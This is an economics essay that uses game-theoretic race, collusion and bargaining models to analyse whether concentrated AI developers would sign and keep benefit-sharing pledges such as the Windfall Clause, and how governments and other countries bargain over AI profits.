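A period here is the time the other firms take to react. If a firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year and has one rival, it would keep to the agreement even if punishment took about seven years to come. With four rivals, punishment would have to come within a little over two years. This is a problem for a windfall promise, because decades may pass before rivals can see whether a developer will pay. With annual payments, they could check every year.

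The price-fixing result carries over to benefit sharing only in part. Suppose that the firms in the earlier examples decide each period whether to share, and that all of them stop for good once one fails to. The minimum discount factors are then:

| Number of firms | Price-fixing | Sharing that gives every firm 0.3 | Sharing that gives the industry 1.2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Cannot pay | 0.67 |
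| 3 | 0.67 | Cannot pay | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

When firms divide a fixed gain, cooperation is easier with fewer of them, though the effect is smaller than in price-fixing. When each signature benefits every firm by the same amount, cooperation is easier with more firms, because each one loses more if it collapses. For example, when ten firms share together, each gains 2 per period, while a firm that stops paying gets 2.7 once and nothing afterwards. The usual claim that concentration helps firms cooperate assumes that they are dividing a fixed gain.

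### Unequal rivals and newcomers

A wide capability gap makes it more likely that one firm will fund a common good alone, but it makes mutual punishment less effective. In the price-fixing model with two firms, the smaller one needs a discount factor of at least 1 minus its market share. With 20 percent of the market, it has to be as patient as each of five equal firms, because cheating could win it the other four-fifths of the customers and it has little to lose. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that unequal market shares usually result from differences in cost or quality, which also make cooperation harder.

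Innovation has a similar effect. A firm that expects a breakthrough to put it far ahead values future cooperation less, and its rivals will have less power to punish it. This describes AI fairly well. A developer that thinks it may soon build a dominant system has little reason to keep a promise to secure its rivals' future cooperation.

Entry is the fourth part of concentration. In the price-fixing model, easy entry undermines an agreement because firms have less to lose by cheating when an entrant may take their future profit anyway. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face a probability μ in each period that an entrant will compete away all their profit. The minimum discount factor is then 1/(2 − μ). With a 50 percent chance of entry, the two firms need to be as patient as three firms that face no entry. With a 75 percent chance, they need to be as patient as five.

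Makers of open-weight models are the most obvious entrants in AI. They trail the leading developers by only a few months, and a contract among those leaders wouldn't cover them. They would benefit from any public goodwill without having pledged anything. (They could reply that giving away a model is already a form of sharing, and that they have no windfall to pledge.)

How much such a free rider hurts the signers again depends on the kind of gain. Olson distinguished between goods that outsiders can enjoy without leaving less for members, such as a lower tax rate, and goods that outsiders take from members, such as sales at a high price. A group seeking the first kind welcomes newcomers and can tolerate some that don't contribute. A group seeking the second may need every firm in the market to take part, because a single outsider can expand until it has taken most of the benefit.

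Suppose signing an agreement costs a developer 1, and each signature produces a gain of 1.2 that all developers split equally. With three developers, each gets 0.4 from every signature, so all three sign and each receives 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If an open-weight company enters, takes an equal share of the gain and doesn't sign, each share drops to 0.3. Each of the three signers then receives only 0.9, which is less than the cost of signing, and the agreement fails. If each signature were instead worth 0.4 to every firm however many there were, the newcomer would make no difference to the signers.

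Signers could protect themselves with a clause that reduces their pledges once outsiders hold a certain share of the market. But the clause would let them pay less whenever competition increased, so the pledges would be worth most to the public if the industry stayed concentrated.

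## What do models of AI races predict?

In the contest described earlier, a joint pledge was worthwhile only if developers gained something else from a slower race. Models of AI races include such a gain, because a slower race makes the winner's technology less likely to cause a disaster.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

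A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The examples here all use an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second-ranked team by a gap Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e) × s. It will let the leader win only if:

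(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is at least 1. With a gap of 0.25 and e of 0.5, it chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.35. Winning that way would give the second team an expected payoff of just under 0.35, compared with 0.3 from losing, so it would accept the lower safety level.

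A disaster becomes more likely as the gap between the best two teams narrows, and that gap is usually smaller when there are more teams. If μ is 2, the most capable team possible has twice the capability that a team must give up to be fully safe. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is then about 23 percent with two teams and 65 percent with ten.

The race is safer when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams. With these numbers, that means full safety for up to four teams. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make it more likely that a strong and careful team wins.

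### Adding a pledge

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. How firms feel about that depends on their donation enmity, written d here, which measures how little they value what the winner gives away. A firm with a donation enmity of 0.4 values each donated dollar at 60 cents, whichever firm donated it. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are:

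winner: 1 − τ × d

loser: (1 − τ) × (1 − e) + τ × (1 − d)

The pledge reduces the winner's payoff by τ × d. But it shrinks the difference between winning and losing from e to (1 − τ) × e, because both firms value the donated part equally. The second firm then has less to gain by cutting corners, so the leader can be safer.

If the winner gives away everything (τ = 1), winning and losing are worth the same. Every firm then chooses full safety and gets 1 − d. Firms that don't yet know who will lead should accept such a pledge if:

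d ≤ 1 − expected payoff without a clause

Bova and colleagues assume an assurance contract that takes effect only if every firm signs. They call the highest acceptable d the donation enmity limit. With a higher limit, firms would sign even if they cared less about the causes that receive the money.

### The number of firms

Each firm has a 1/n chance of winning the race, so without a clause its expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by (1/n + (n − 1)/n × (1 − e)). With two firms, that is 0.771 × 0.75, or about 0.58, so the limit is 0.42.

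| Firms | Chance of avoiding disaster without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Donation enmity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In a two-firm race, a developer would commit to donating the whole prize only if it valued each donated dollar at 58 cents or more, compared with 19 cents in a ten-firm race. On this measure, having fewer firms makes each one less willing to share.

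Danger explains only part of this. With no risk of disaster, the limit would still be 0.25 for two firms and 0.45 for ten. A firm in a crowded race will probably lose, so the money it signs away will probably be a rival's. With three or more firms and a risk of disaster, the limit is above 0.5. A firm would then sign even if it would rather let a rival keep the money than give it to the chosen causes, because the clause also prevents a disaster.

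These figures compare a clause that every developer has signed with no clause. They leave out the difficulty of getting ten developers to sign instead of two.

### The capability gap

A firm that already knows it is ahead faces a different choice. Suppose that donation enmity is 0.4 and the gap is 0.25, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a payoff of 0.50. If s is the leader's safety without a clause, the smallest pledge that brings it to full safety is:

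τ = (1 − s)/(1 − d × s) = 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent

The leader then gets 1 − 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.75. It gives away most of the prize and still does better, because it no longer has an even chance of ending up with nothing. The second firm also gains.

| Capability gap | Smallest pledge that ensures full safety | Leader's payoff without and with it | Second firm's payoff without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
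| 0.1 | 87% | 0.20 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| 0.5 or more | None needed | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader is already completely safe and only loses by signing. The 62.5 percent pledge would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.75.

The pledges in the table are far bigger than the 9.8 percent in the Windfall Clause's worked example. With a gap of 0.25, a 9.8 percent pledge would raise the leader's payoff only from 0.50 to 0.51 and lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 47 percent. If the model is roughly right, a clause of that size might still be worth having for the money it raises, but it wouldn't slow a race much.

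A wide gap is also more likely when there are fewer firms. With μ = 2 and n firms, the chance that the leader is at least 0.5 ahead is 0.75ⁿ, which is 56 percent with two firms, 42 percent with three, 24 percent with five and 6 percent with ten. So a race with few firms is more likely to have a leader with nothing to gain from a pledge. The narrow and changing lead at the top of the AI industry looks more like a small gap, although no benchmark measures capability in the model's units.

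### Signing early or late

Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, which firms choose before they know anyone's capability, with a late one, which they choose once they know everyone's. The late limit is 1/(1 + s), where s is again the leader's safety without a clause. With two firms, the late limit averages about 0.59, compared with 0.42 for an early clause. With ten firms, it is slightly lower than the early limit, at about 0.77 compared with 0.81. They conclude that a late clause is often easier to agree on, and that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause once they learned their positions.

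That conclusion looks too optimistic, at least for a race between a few firms. The average includes leaders that are already safe, each with a limit of 0.5, even though no pledge would benefit them. These leaders make up 56 percent of leaders in the two-firm example.

Comparing the firms' payoffs with and without a clause is less encouraging. Suppose that the firms sign an early clause that gives away the whole prize, and that donation enmity is 0.4. Every firm then gets 0.6. A leader that is later more than 0.3 ahead would have got more than 0.6 without the clause, so it would want to cancel. This happens 72 percent of the time with two firms, 61 percent with three, 44 percent with five and 20 percent with ten. The losing firms never want to cancel, since they can't get more than 0.5 without the clause. Higher enmity would lower these percentages.

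A clause signed early works like insurance, because firms agree to it before they know who will need it. The firm that takes the lead may later regret signing. This is a case of time inconsistency, and it is more common when there are fewer firms. A small group of developers might therefore sign early willingly, but would need stronger enforcement to keep the eventual leader from withdrawing.

### If signing is optional

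The assurance contract matters a great deal to these results. Suppose instead that each of two firms can sign separately, with a gap of 0.25, a donation enmity of 0.4 and a pledge of 62.5 percent. The same equations then give:

| Who signs | Leader's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Leader only | 0.43 | 0.32 | 43% |
| Second firm only | 0.75 | 0.38 | 25% |
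| Both | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0% |

The second firm gains by signing the pledge, whether or not the leader signs. Signing makes winning less attractive to the second firm, so the leader can be more careful without losing the race. The leader loses by signing alone and gains nothing by signing after its rival has. If the leader doesn't sign, the public gets no money, because the leader wins the race and has promised nothing.

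The leader has more reason to sign when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 0.1 and a pledge of 87 percent, a leader whose rival has signed can raise its payoff from 0.43 to 0.65 by signing too. With a gap of 0.4 and a pledge of 29 percent, it would get 0.88 by signing and 0.92 by staying out, so it free rides. Two closely matched developers could therefore both sign even without an assurance contract, but a leader that is far ahead probably wouldn't.

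But every close rival has to sign. If a third firm exactly as capable as the second refused, a leader that had signed would be back at 0.43, because the third firm could still win the whole prize by cutting corners. A market with more firms has more potential holdouts, which works against the earlier finding that more rivals make each firm more willing to sign.

### Other assumptions

Bova and colleagues assume that a windfall always comes with a risk of disaster. If a developer could earn enormous profits from safe technology, the pledge would only make it worse off. With a gap of 0.25, the 62.5 percent pledge leaves the leader 0.25 better off in a dangerous race and 0.25 worse off in a harmless one. The leader would therefore sign only if it thought a dangerous race was more likely than a harmless one.

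They also assume that a disaster hurts all firms equally. Suppose instead that a failure ruined only the firm responsible, and the second firm got a payoff of 0.5 whether the leader succeeded or failed. The second firm would then cut corners only if doing so gave it a better than even chance of success. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.75 without a clause and get a payoff of 0.75, and the same pledge would gain it nothing. The case for signing is therefore strongest for disasters that hurt every firm and weak for ordinary product failures, which can benefit a firm's rivals.

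The pledge also has no effect on safety in this model if firms place no value on the donations (d = 1), because it then shrinks the payoffs from winning and losing in the same proportion. Larks's objection applies here too, since a pledge could make the race worse if the winner's executives chose the recipients. The model assumes that the winner pays, but a company that had just won such a race might be hard to force to pay.

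### Evolutionary models

Real companies may not calculate their best response this carefully. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Teams that ignore safety move faster, but each risks losing everything it has earned in a setback.

Suppose that ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is much larger than the income along the way. If every team is unsafe, the prize comes 1.5 times as quickly, which is worth it only if the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival, while two teams of the same kind split it. In an evenly mixed population, unsafe teams therefore win three times as much on average, and win it 1.5 times as quickly. They spread unless the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78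 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, teams end up unsafe even though they would all do better by being safe.

Han and colleagues found much the same pattern with more than two teams, and when one team's setback also hurt the others. If teams placed no value on the donations, a profit pledge would not move either boundary, because it would cut the prize by the same fraction for safe and unsafe winners, and losers get no prize either way. A pledge might change this result only if it made the prize small relative to ordinary income.

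*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies optional promises in the same kind of race. Before competing, two teams can agree to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that breaks it is slowed down as punishment, while a team that refuses to sign can take risks freely.

When risk was low, most teams didn't sign the safety agreement and cut corners on safety, which was also best for the group. When risk was very high, most teams acted safely without signing. At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful strategy was to sign, act safely with other signers, punish those who cheated, and cut corners against teams that refused to sign. When punishment was weak, some teams signed and then cheated.

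Refusing to sign gains a firm nothing in that middle range because signers stop being careful when they face an outsider. A profit pledge doesn't trigger any such response to outsiders, and in the two-firm example above, the leader benefits from its rival's signature without signing anything. The promises in the model are also about safety, not money, and Han and colleagues point out that the Windfall Clause would need more new legal mechanisms than a safety agreement.

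Some experimental evidence supports the idea that pressure comes from the firm that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated two-player game in which unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps per round and safe development moved a player one step. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units. Falling behind led players to take risks.

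### Newer race models

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models prize sharing directly. Two players decide when to deploy an advanced AI. A disaster harms both players equally, whoever deployed first, so its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

For example, suppose deployment costs 100, a disaster costs each player 1,000, and there is a 90 percent chance that the AI is safe. A player would deploy first once the prize was worth 100/0.9, or about 111. But the two players together would gain only if it was worth more than (100 + 2 × 0.1 × 1,000)/0.9, or about 333. In Tan's model, giving the loser a third of the prize raises the deployment threshold to exactly that level.

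Tan describes this as a windfall clause, but the money goes to the rival. If it went to the public instead, and neither player valued the donation, the winner would have to give away two-thirds of the prize to cause the same delay. The payment would make winning less attractive without making losing any better. The rival would also have less reason to agree, since it would receive nothing.

Other recent models suggest that the most dangerous races might slow down without any pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or hold back, and at high risk only holding back is stable. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm wants to stop if its rival also stops and the danger is high enough. Both stop by a definite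 point if each can immediately see the other stop, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

This weakens the argument that danger makes firms want a clause, because a clause adds little safety if the firms would slow down anyway. Knowing a rival's capability is usually dangerous in the one-shot race, but when firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Neither model includes prize sharing, and both focus on two firms, so they can't show how the number of firms affects a pledge.

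*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) varies the number of labs. Each lab has a business worth B if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. In an illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. With three labs, each puts half its computing power into research. If one of the three slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule.

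A smaller prize slows everyone. Cutting it from 3B to B in the three-lab race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A pledge by every lab to give two-thirds of the prize to the public would have this effect even if the labs placed no value on the donations. (That differs from the model of Bova and colleagues because a losing lab here keeps its own business, which the pledge doesn't touch.)

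Gan doesn't consider whether labs would accept such a pledge, but the model's payoffs give an answer. A lab's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by a discount for delay and by the value of its business plus its expected share of the prize. With three labs:

without the pledge: 0.25 × 0.96 × 2B = 0.48B

with the pledge: 0.51 × 0.93 × 1.33B = 0.64B (from unrounded figures)

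Each of the three labs gains about a third from the pledge. With two labs, the same pledge would reduce each one's payoff from about 1.1B to 0.9B. Two labs already race less hard, so the pledge removes less danger, and each lab gives up a larger expected prize. This supports the finding that fewer firms have less reason to sign, although the size of the effect depends on assuming a very high chance of catastrophe.

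The effect of adding labs also depends on how danger grows with their number. Gan's main case assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace of research is the same however many labs there are, so each lab accounts for less of it as more join. If every lab instead adds the same amount of danger, the pressure to win the prize peaks at three labs and then declines, though the total risk still rises with each lab in the cases Gan calculated.

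## How does concentration change the bargain between developers and governments?

The race models leave out governments, but O'Keefe and colleagues expected protection from heavy taxes to be one benefit of signing. A developer that fears a heavy tax may offer something smaller now to avoid it, much as the Bell telephone company and the big tobacco companies made concessions to end government lawsuits. Concentration can make the threat of a heavy tax stronger or weaker.

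### The price of avoiding a levy

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two reasonable parties will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over their outside options. If they are bargaining over money and neither minds risk, they split the gain evenly.

Suppose that a levy would take 50 from a developer. It has a 20 percent chance of passing, would add 10 in legal costs if it passed, and costs the developer 4 to lobby against. Without a deal, the developer expects to lose:

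0.2 × (50 + 10) + 4 = 16

The public expects to receive 0.2 × 50 = 10, so both sides gain from any payment between 10 and 16. The difference of 6 is what the developer would otherwise expect to spend on lawyers and lobbyists, and splitting it evenly gives a payment of 13.

Negotiating skill can't change the payment by more than 3 in either direction. The chance that the levy passes matters much more:

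| Chance that the levy passes | Most the developer will give | Least the public will accept | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 40% | 28 | 20 | 24 |

The effect of concentration on the payment depends on whether industry lobbying or voter alarm is stronger. If a concentrated industry lobbies well enough to halve the chance from 20 percent, the payment falls from 13 to 7.5. If concentration alarms voters and doubles the chance, the payment rises to 24. If both happen, the chance and the payment stay the same.

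Larger profits alone make little difference to the pledged share. Suppose the levy of 50 is a fifth of a profit of 250, so the payment of 13 is 5.2 percent of profit. If profit doubled and nothing else changed, the levy would take 100 and the payment would rise to 23, or 4.6 percent of profit. Larger profits raise the share only if they also make the levy more likely.

The number of firms matters because a levy usually threatens the whole industry. If three equal developers shared the same total expected loss of 16, each would give up to about 5.3 to stop the levy. The public would want at least 10, so no developer would pay that alone. One firm would do so only if it bore at least 62.5 percent (10/16) of the industry's expected losses, and its rivals would then escape the levy for free. A government can avoid this problem by exempting only the developers that pay.

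### Acting before a law is proposed

A developer can act before negotiations begin. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat politics rather like a market that consumers can enter at a cost. Firms can discourage them from entering by voluntarily restraining themselves, because consumers then have less to gain from a law.

Suppose voters must spend 8 on a campaign to get a 20 percent chance of a levy, and the levy would only bring the developer's total contribution up to 50. If the developer has given nothing, the campaign is worth 0.2 × 50 − 8 = 2 to voters. If it has already given 10, the campaign is worth 0.2 × 40 − 8 = 0. The developer can therefore give 10 and avoid a fight that would cost it 16.

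If the campaign costs voters 10 or more, the developer has no reason to give anything. If it costs 7, the developer has to give 15 to prevent it. If it costs 6, the developer would have to give 20, so it would rather fight or negotiate. Voters may find it easier to organize against three famous companies than against thirty obscure ones. That could increase voluntary sharing until preventing the campaign costs the developer too much.

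Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was. Companies cut their releases when membership grew. This is reasonable evidence that companies respond to political threats, although places with more conservationists may also have customers and workers who object to pollution. Those companies could also cut their releases at the time, whereas a pledge to share future profits may cost an AI developer nothing for decades. Voters might not accept such a pledge as a substitute for a law.

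A voluntary deal can also be a sign that the government is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to such agreements when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In the levy example, both sides could announce a payment of 7.5 as a success, even though the public would be getting less because the industry had lobbied well. The size and enforceability of a pledge are therefore better evidence of the government's bargaining power than its existence.

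### Do concentrated industries lobby better?

In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2011) studied American companies' spending on trade lobbying from 1999 to 2001. They found that in industries where the four largest firms produced more of the output, firms did more of their lobbying individually and less through trade associations. This differs from Olson's theory, which suggests that a few large firms should find it easier to pay for lobbying together.

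They argue that a company with a distinctive product can gain from a tariff that protects only that product. If customers can easily switch to another domestic product, the company can't raise its price much, so it prefers an industry-wide tariff. Consistent with this, firms in their data with more interchangeable products lobbied together more.

For AI, these two findings point in opposite directions. The industry is concentrated, which suggests developers will lobby separately, but its leading models are close substitutes, which suggests they will lobby together. A levy on every developer's profits would probably unite them. A deal that exempted individual signers could divide them, because each could seek its own exemption.

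Bombardini and Trebbi measured how firms lobby but not how often they succeed. They say earlier evidence is ambiguous on whether concentration brings political influence. In a 2009 working paper, they found that industries that lobbied through associations got more tariff protection than those whose firms mostly lobbied alone, though they left open why. This evidence only weakly supports the idea that concentration would halve the chance of a levy, and might even count against it. But blocking a new tax may be easier than winning a tariff, which requires the government to act.

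### Does concentration alarm voters?

The public seems willing to take a large share of AI companies. Verasight (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 1,690 American adults in June. Nearly seven in ten supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, as Diamant (2026) reported in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*. Support was still 64 percent overall, and 48 percent among Republicans, when the pollsters told people that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has introduced a bill to do this, backed the idea.

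These numbers may overstate the threat to developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, notes that survey wording can affect results and that opponents of the transfer object on grounds of property rights and investment. The research group CSAIP tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 Americans, giving them arguments for and against, and warned in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) that some policies large enough to deal with AI's effects would struggle to win public support. Concern also differs by party. In a September YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

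It is also unclear how much of this support comes from concentration. Stanciuc links the support to layoffs at technology companies, which made up nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would presumably be angry whether three companies or thirty had built it. Concentration may matter more because it makes developers easier to tax. A government can collect half the stock of three companies much more easily than a small sum from each of thousands.

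Even a law that is unlikely to pass can justify a large payment to avoid it. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June. A law that took half the company's stock would cost its owners about $425 billion. If they thought such a law had a 4 percent chance of passing, their expected loss would be about $17 billion, so they would do better to give away up to 2 percent of the company, provided that this removed the threat.

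### Paying for protection

A developer may want more from a government than to avoid a levy. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) warns that a public fund holding AI shares may simply protect the companies from regulation and competition. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) similarly warns that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits.

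Protection makes the developer willing to share more, but the public can still end up worse off. Suppose the government in the levy example also agrees to keep out new competitors, which is worth 8 to the developer. The developer would now share up to 24 instead of 16. If the government's negotiators ignore the effect on customers, an even split gives the public 17 instead of 13. But the extra 8 comes from customers, who pay higher prices. That leaves the public with a net 9, less than the 10 it could have expected from the levy without a deal.

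Governments can affect how easily rivals enter the market, which makes a developer's large pledge harder to interpret. The developer might offer more because it fears the government, or because it hopes the government will keep rivals out.

### Investments that can't move

The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how bargaining power shifts after a foreign company invests in a country. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose between countries, so governments offer good terms to attract it. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date.

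Data centers have the same problem. Suppose one costs 100 to build and will earn 130 before local taxes, and another state would charge 10 in tax for an identical site. Before construction, the first state can charge no more than 10. After construction, the company could recover only 40 by selling or moving the equipment. It will therefore stay as long as it keeps at least 40, so the state can now charge up to 90. At 90, the company would lose 60 on its investment whether it stayed or left.

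An AI developer is less vulnerable than a mining company for several reasons. It can ship its chips elsewhere, and if it could recover 70 this way, the most the state could charge would fall from 90 to 60. Chips also become outdated, so a state that taxes one generation heavily may not get the next. A developer can copy a model to another country far more easily than a company can move a mine. Many developers also rent computing power, which leaves most of the risk with the owner of the data center.

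Governments still gain bargaining power as developers and their suppliers commit trillions of dollars to buildings and power connections. When many states compete for a few large investors, the investors can demand low taxes before they build. But a few huge sites in one place are tempting to tax later, and their owners can't credibly threaten to move them.

If a developer expects this, it will pay less for a government's promise. Suppose the developer in the levy example makes a deal, but a later legislature still has a 10 percent chance of passing the levy. The developer would still expect to lose 10, including its lobbying spending, so it would pay at most 6 for the deal. The public would keep an expected 5 from the levy, so it would accept 5 or more. Splitting the difference gives a price of 5.5, compared with 13 if the government could promise never to impose the levy.

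Giving the government shares may help with this. If the government owned a fifth of the developer, a levy of 50 would reduce the value of its holding by 10. But a safety rule that cost the developer 50 would also cost the government 10, and critics of public ownership worry about this conflict of interest.

### Home voters and everyone else

So far, "the public" has meant the people of the country that could impose the levy. In the example, they will accept no less than 10 and the developer will give no more than 16, which leaves at most 6 for anyone abroad in the same deal. If the chance of a levy doubles to 40 percent, the developer's limit rises to 28, but the home public's minimum rises to 20, so the most that can go abroad rises only to 8. If concentration makes home voters angrier, nearly all the extra money will probably go to them.

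Many people think this distribution is unfair. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. Their reasons include human rights, the luck of where a person is born and the contribution of past generations to shared knowledge. They accept that the human rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, so that argument supports payments to the poorest more clearly than equal payments to everyone.

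*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes the related argument that AI's value may depend on workers, data, energy and natural resources from many countries. The country where a developer is based therefore isn't the only one with a legitimate claim to the profits. Other countries might get a share by taxing payments to the developer at the point of sale, by dividing its taxable profit among countries by formula, or through an internationally governed fund.

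But a moral claim doesn't give a country much bargaining power. A large country can threaten to tax or restrict a developer's sales. South Korea has leading memory-chip makers, and a senior presidential official there has proposed a "citizen dividend" from AI profits, as 鲍 reported in *美国版"AI全民红利"？*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A poor country with few paying customers and no essential supplies has almost nothing to withhold, so bargaining alone would leave it with very little.

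Home governments could tax AI profits and use the money to increase foreign aid, but voters may object, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues also think companies lack strong incentives to share profits voluntarily on a large scale.

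A government might share AI abroad for strategic reasons. It could offer other countries money or access in return for following safety standards or supporting it against a rival. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Countries that matter to that rivalry might therefore receive offers from both sides, while the poorest might receive none.

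These offers come with risks. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could restrict exports that other countries could otherwise have bought, then present easing those restrictions as benefit sharing. It could also wait until another country's schools and hospitals rely on its models, then threaten to cut off access. This reverses Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the country receiving the technology has made the investment it can't move. Market concentration strengthens the threat if the few leading developers are all in one or two countries, since the recipient then has no other supplier. Open-weight models weaken it, because a country can keep using a model it has already downloaded.

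## Why would a dominant developer keep its promise?

A developer can break its deal with a government, and so can a later legislature. The developer has the strongest reason to do so when it earns the money it promised to share.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard account of time inconsistency. They call a plan consistent if continuing it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened. The best plan often fails this test, even when the planner is not short-sighted, because much of its value comes from how people respond to it in advance. For example, a government can encourage invention by promising patents. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government does best to withhold the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

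A benefit-sharing commitment works the same way. Suppose a believable promise to share 5 percent would raise a developer's gains from 100 to 110, through easier hiring and gentler regulation. The developer would keep 104.5, compared with 100 if it promised nothing. But once it has hired the staff and avoided stricter regulation, it could break the promise and keep all 110. If everyone expects that, nobody responds to the promise and the developer gets only 100, which is 4.5 less than it would keep if it were unable to break its promise.

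In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom to act, as long as others can see that they have done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy expects it to fight. Schelling also pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable, because few people would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it.

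### The keep-or-break test

When payment falls due, a developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if:

cost of sharing ≤ expected legal penalties + lost trade and trust

The cost of sharing is the sum the developer owes, plus anything else it would gain by escaping the promise, such as new investment. The expected legal penalty is the chance that somebody sues and wins, multiplied by the amount the court would take. Lost trade and trust covers the loss of customers, staff and political goodwill.

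If a court can only make the developer pay what it already owed, the legal penalty is too small to make it keep its promise unless it is certain to lose in court. A developer that owes 100 and has a 70 percent chance of losing expects to pay 70 if it breaks the promise. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would also lose it trade and trust worth at least 30.

Concentration affects every term. In this illustration, each developer owes a tenth of its profit:

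| Developer | Sum owed | Expected legal penalty | Lost trade and trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 100, close rivals | 10 | 5 | 8 | Keeps |
| Profit of 1,000, close rivals | 100 | 50 | 80 | Keeps |
| Profit of 1,000, no close rivals | 100 | 50 | 20 | Breaks |
| The same, under closer scrutiny | 100 | 85 | 20 | Keeps |
| The same, with influence over the enforcer | 100 | 30 | 20 | Breaks |

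Larger profits don't change a developer's incentive to keep its promise if the penalties for breaking it grow in proportion. But the sum owed may grow faster than the penalties, because the Windfall Clause's rates rise with profit. A larger sum also justifies spending more on a legal fight. The firm in the clause's worked example owes $488 billion for one year, so cutting its chance of having to pay by one percentage point would justify nearly $5 billion in legal fees. The distributor has as much at stake, but it may not have the money to fight.

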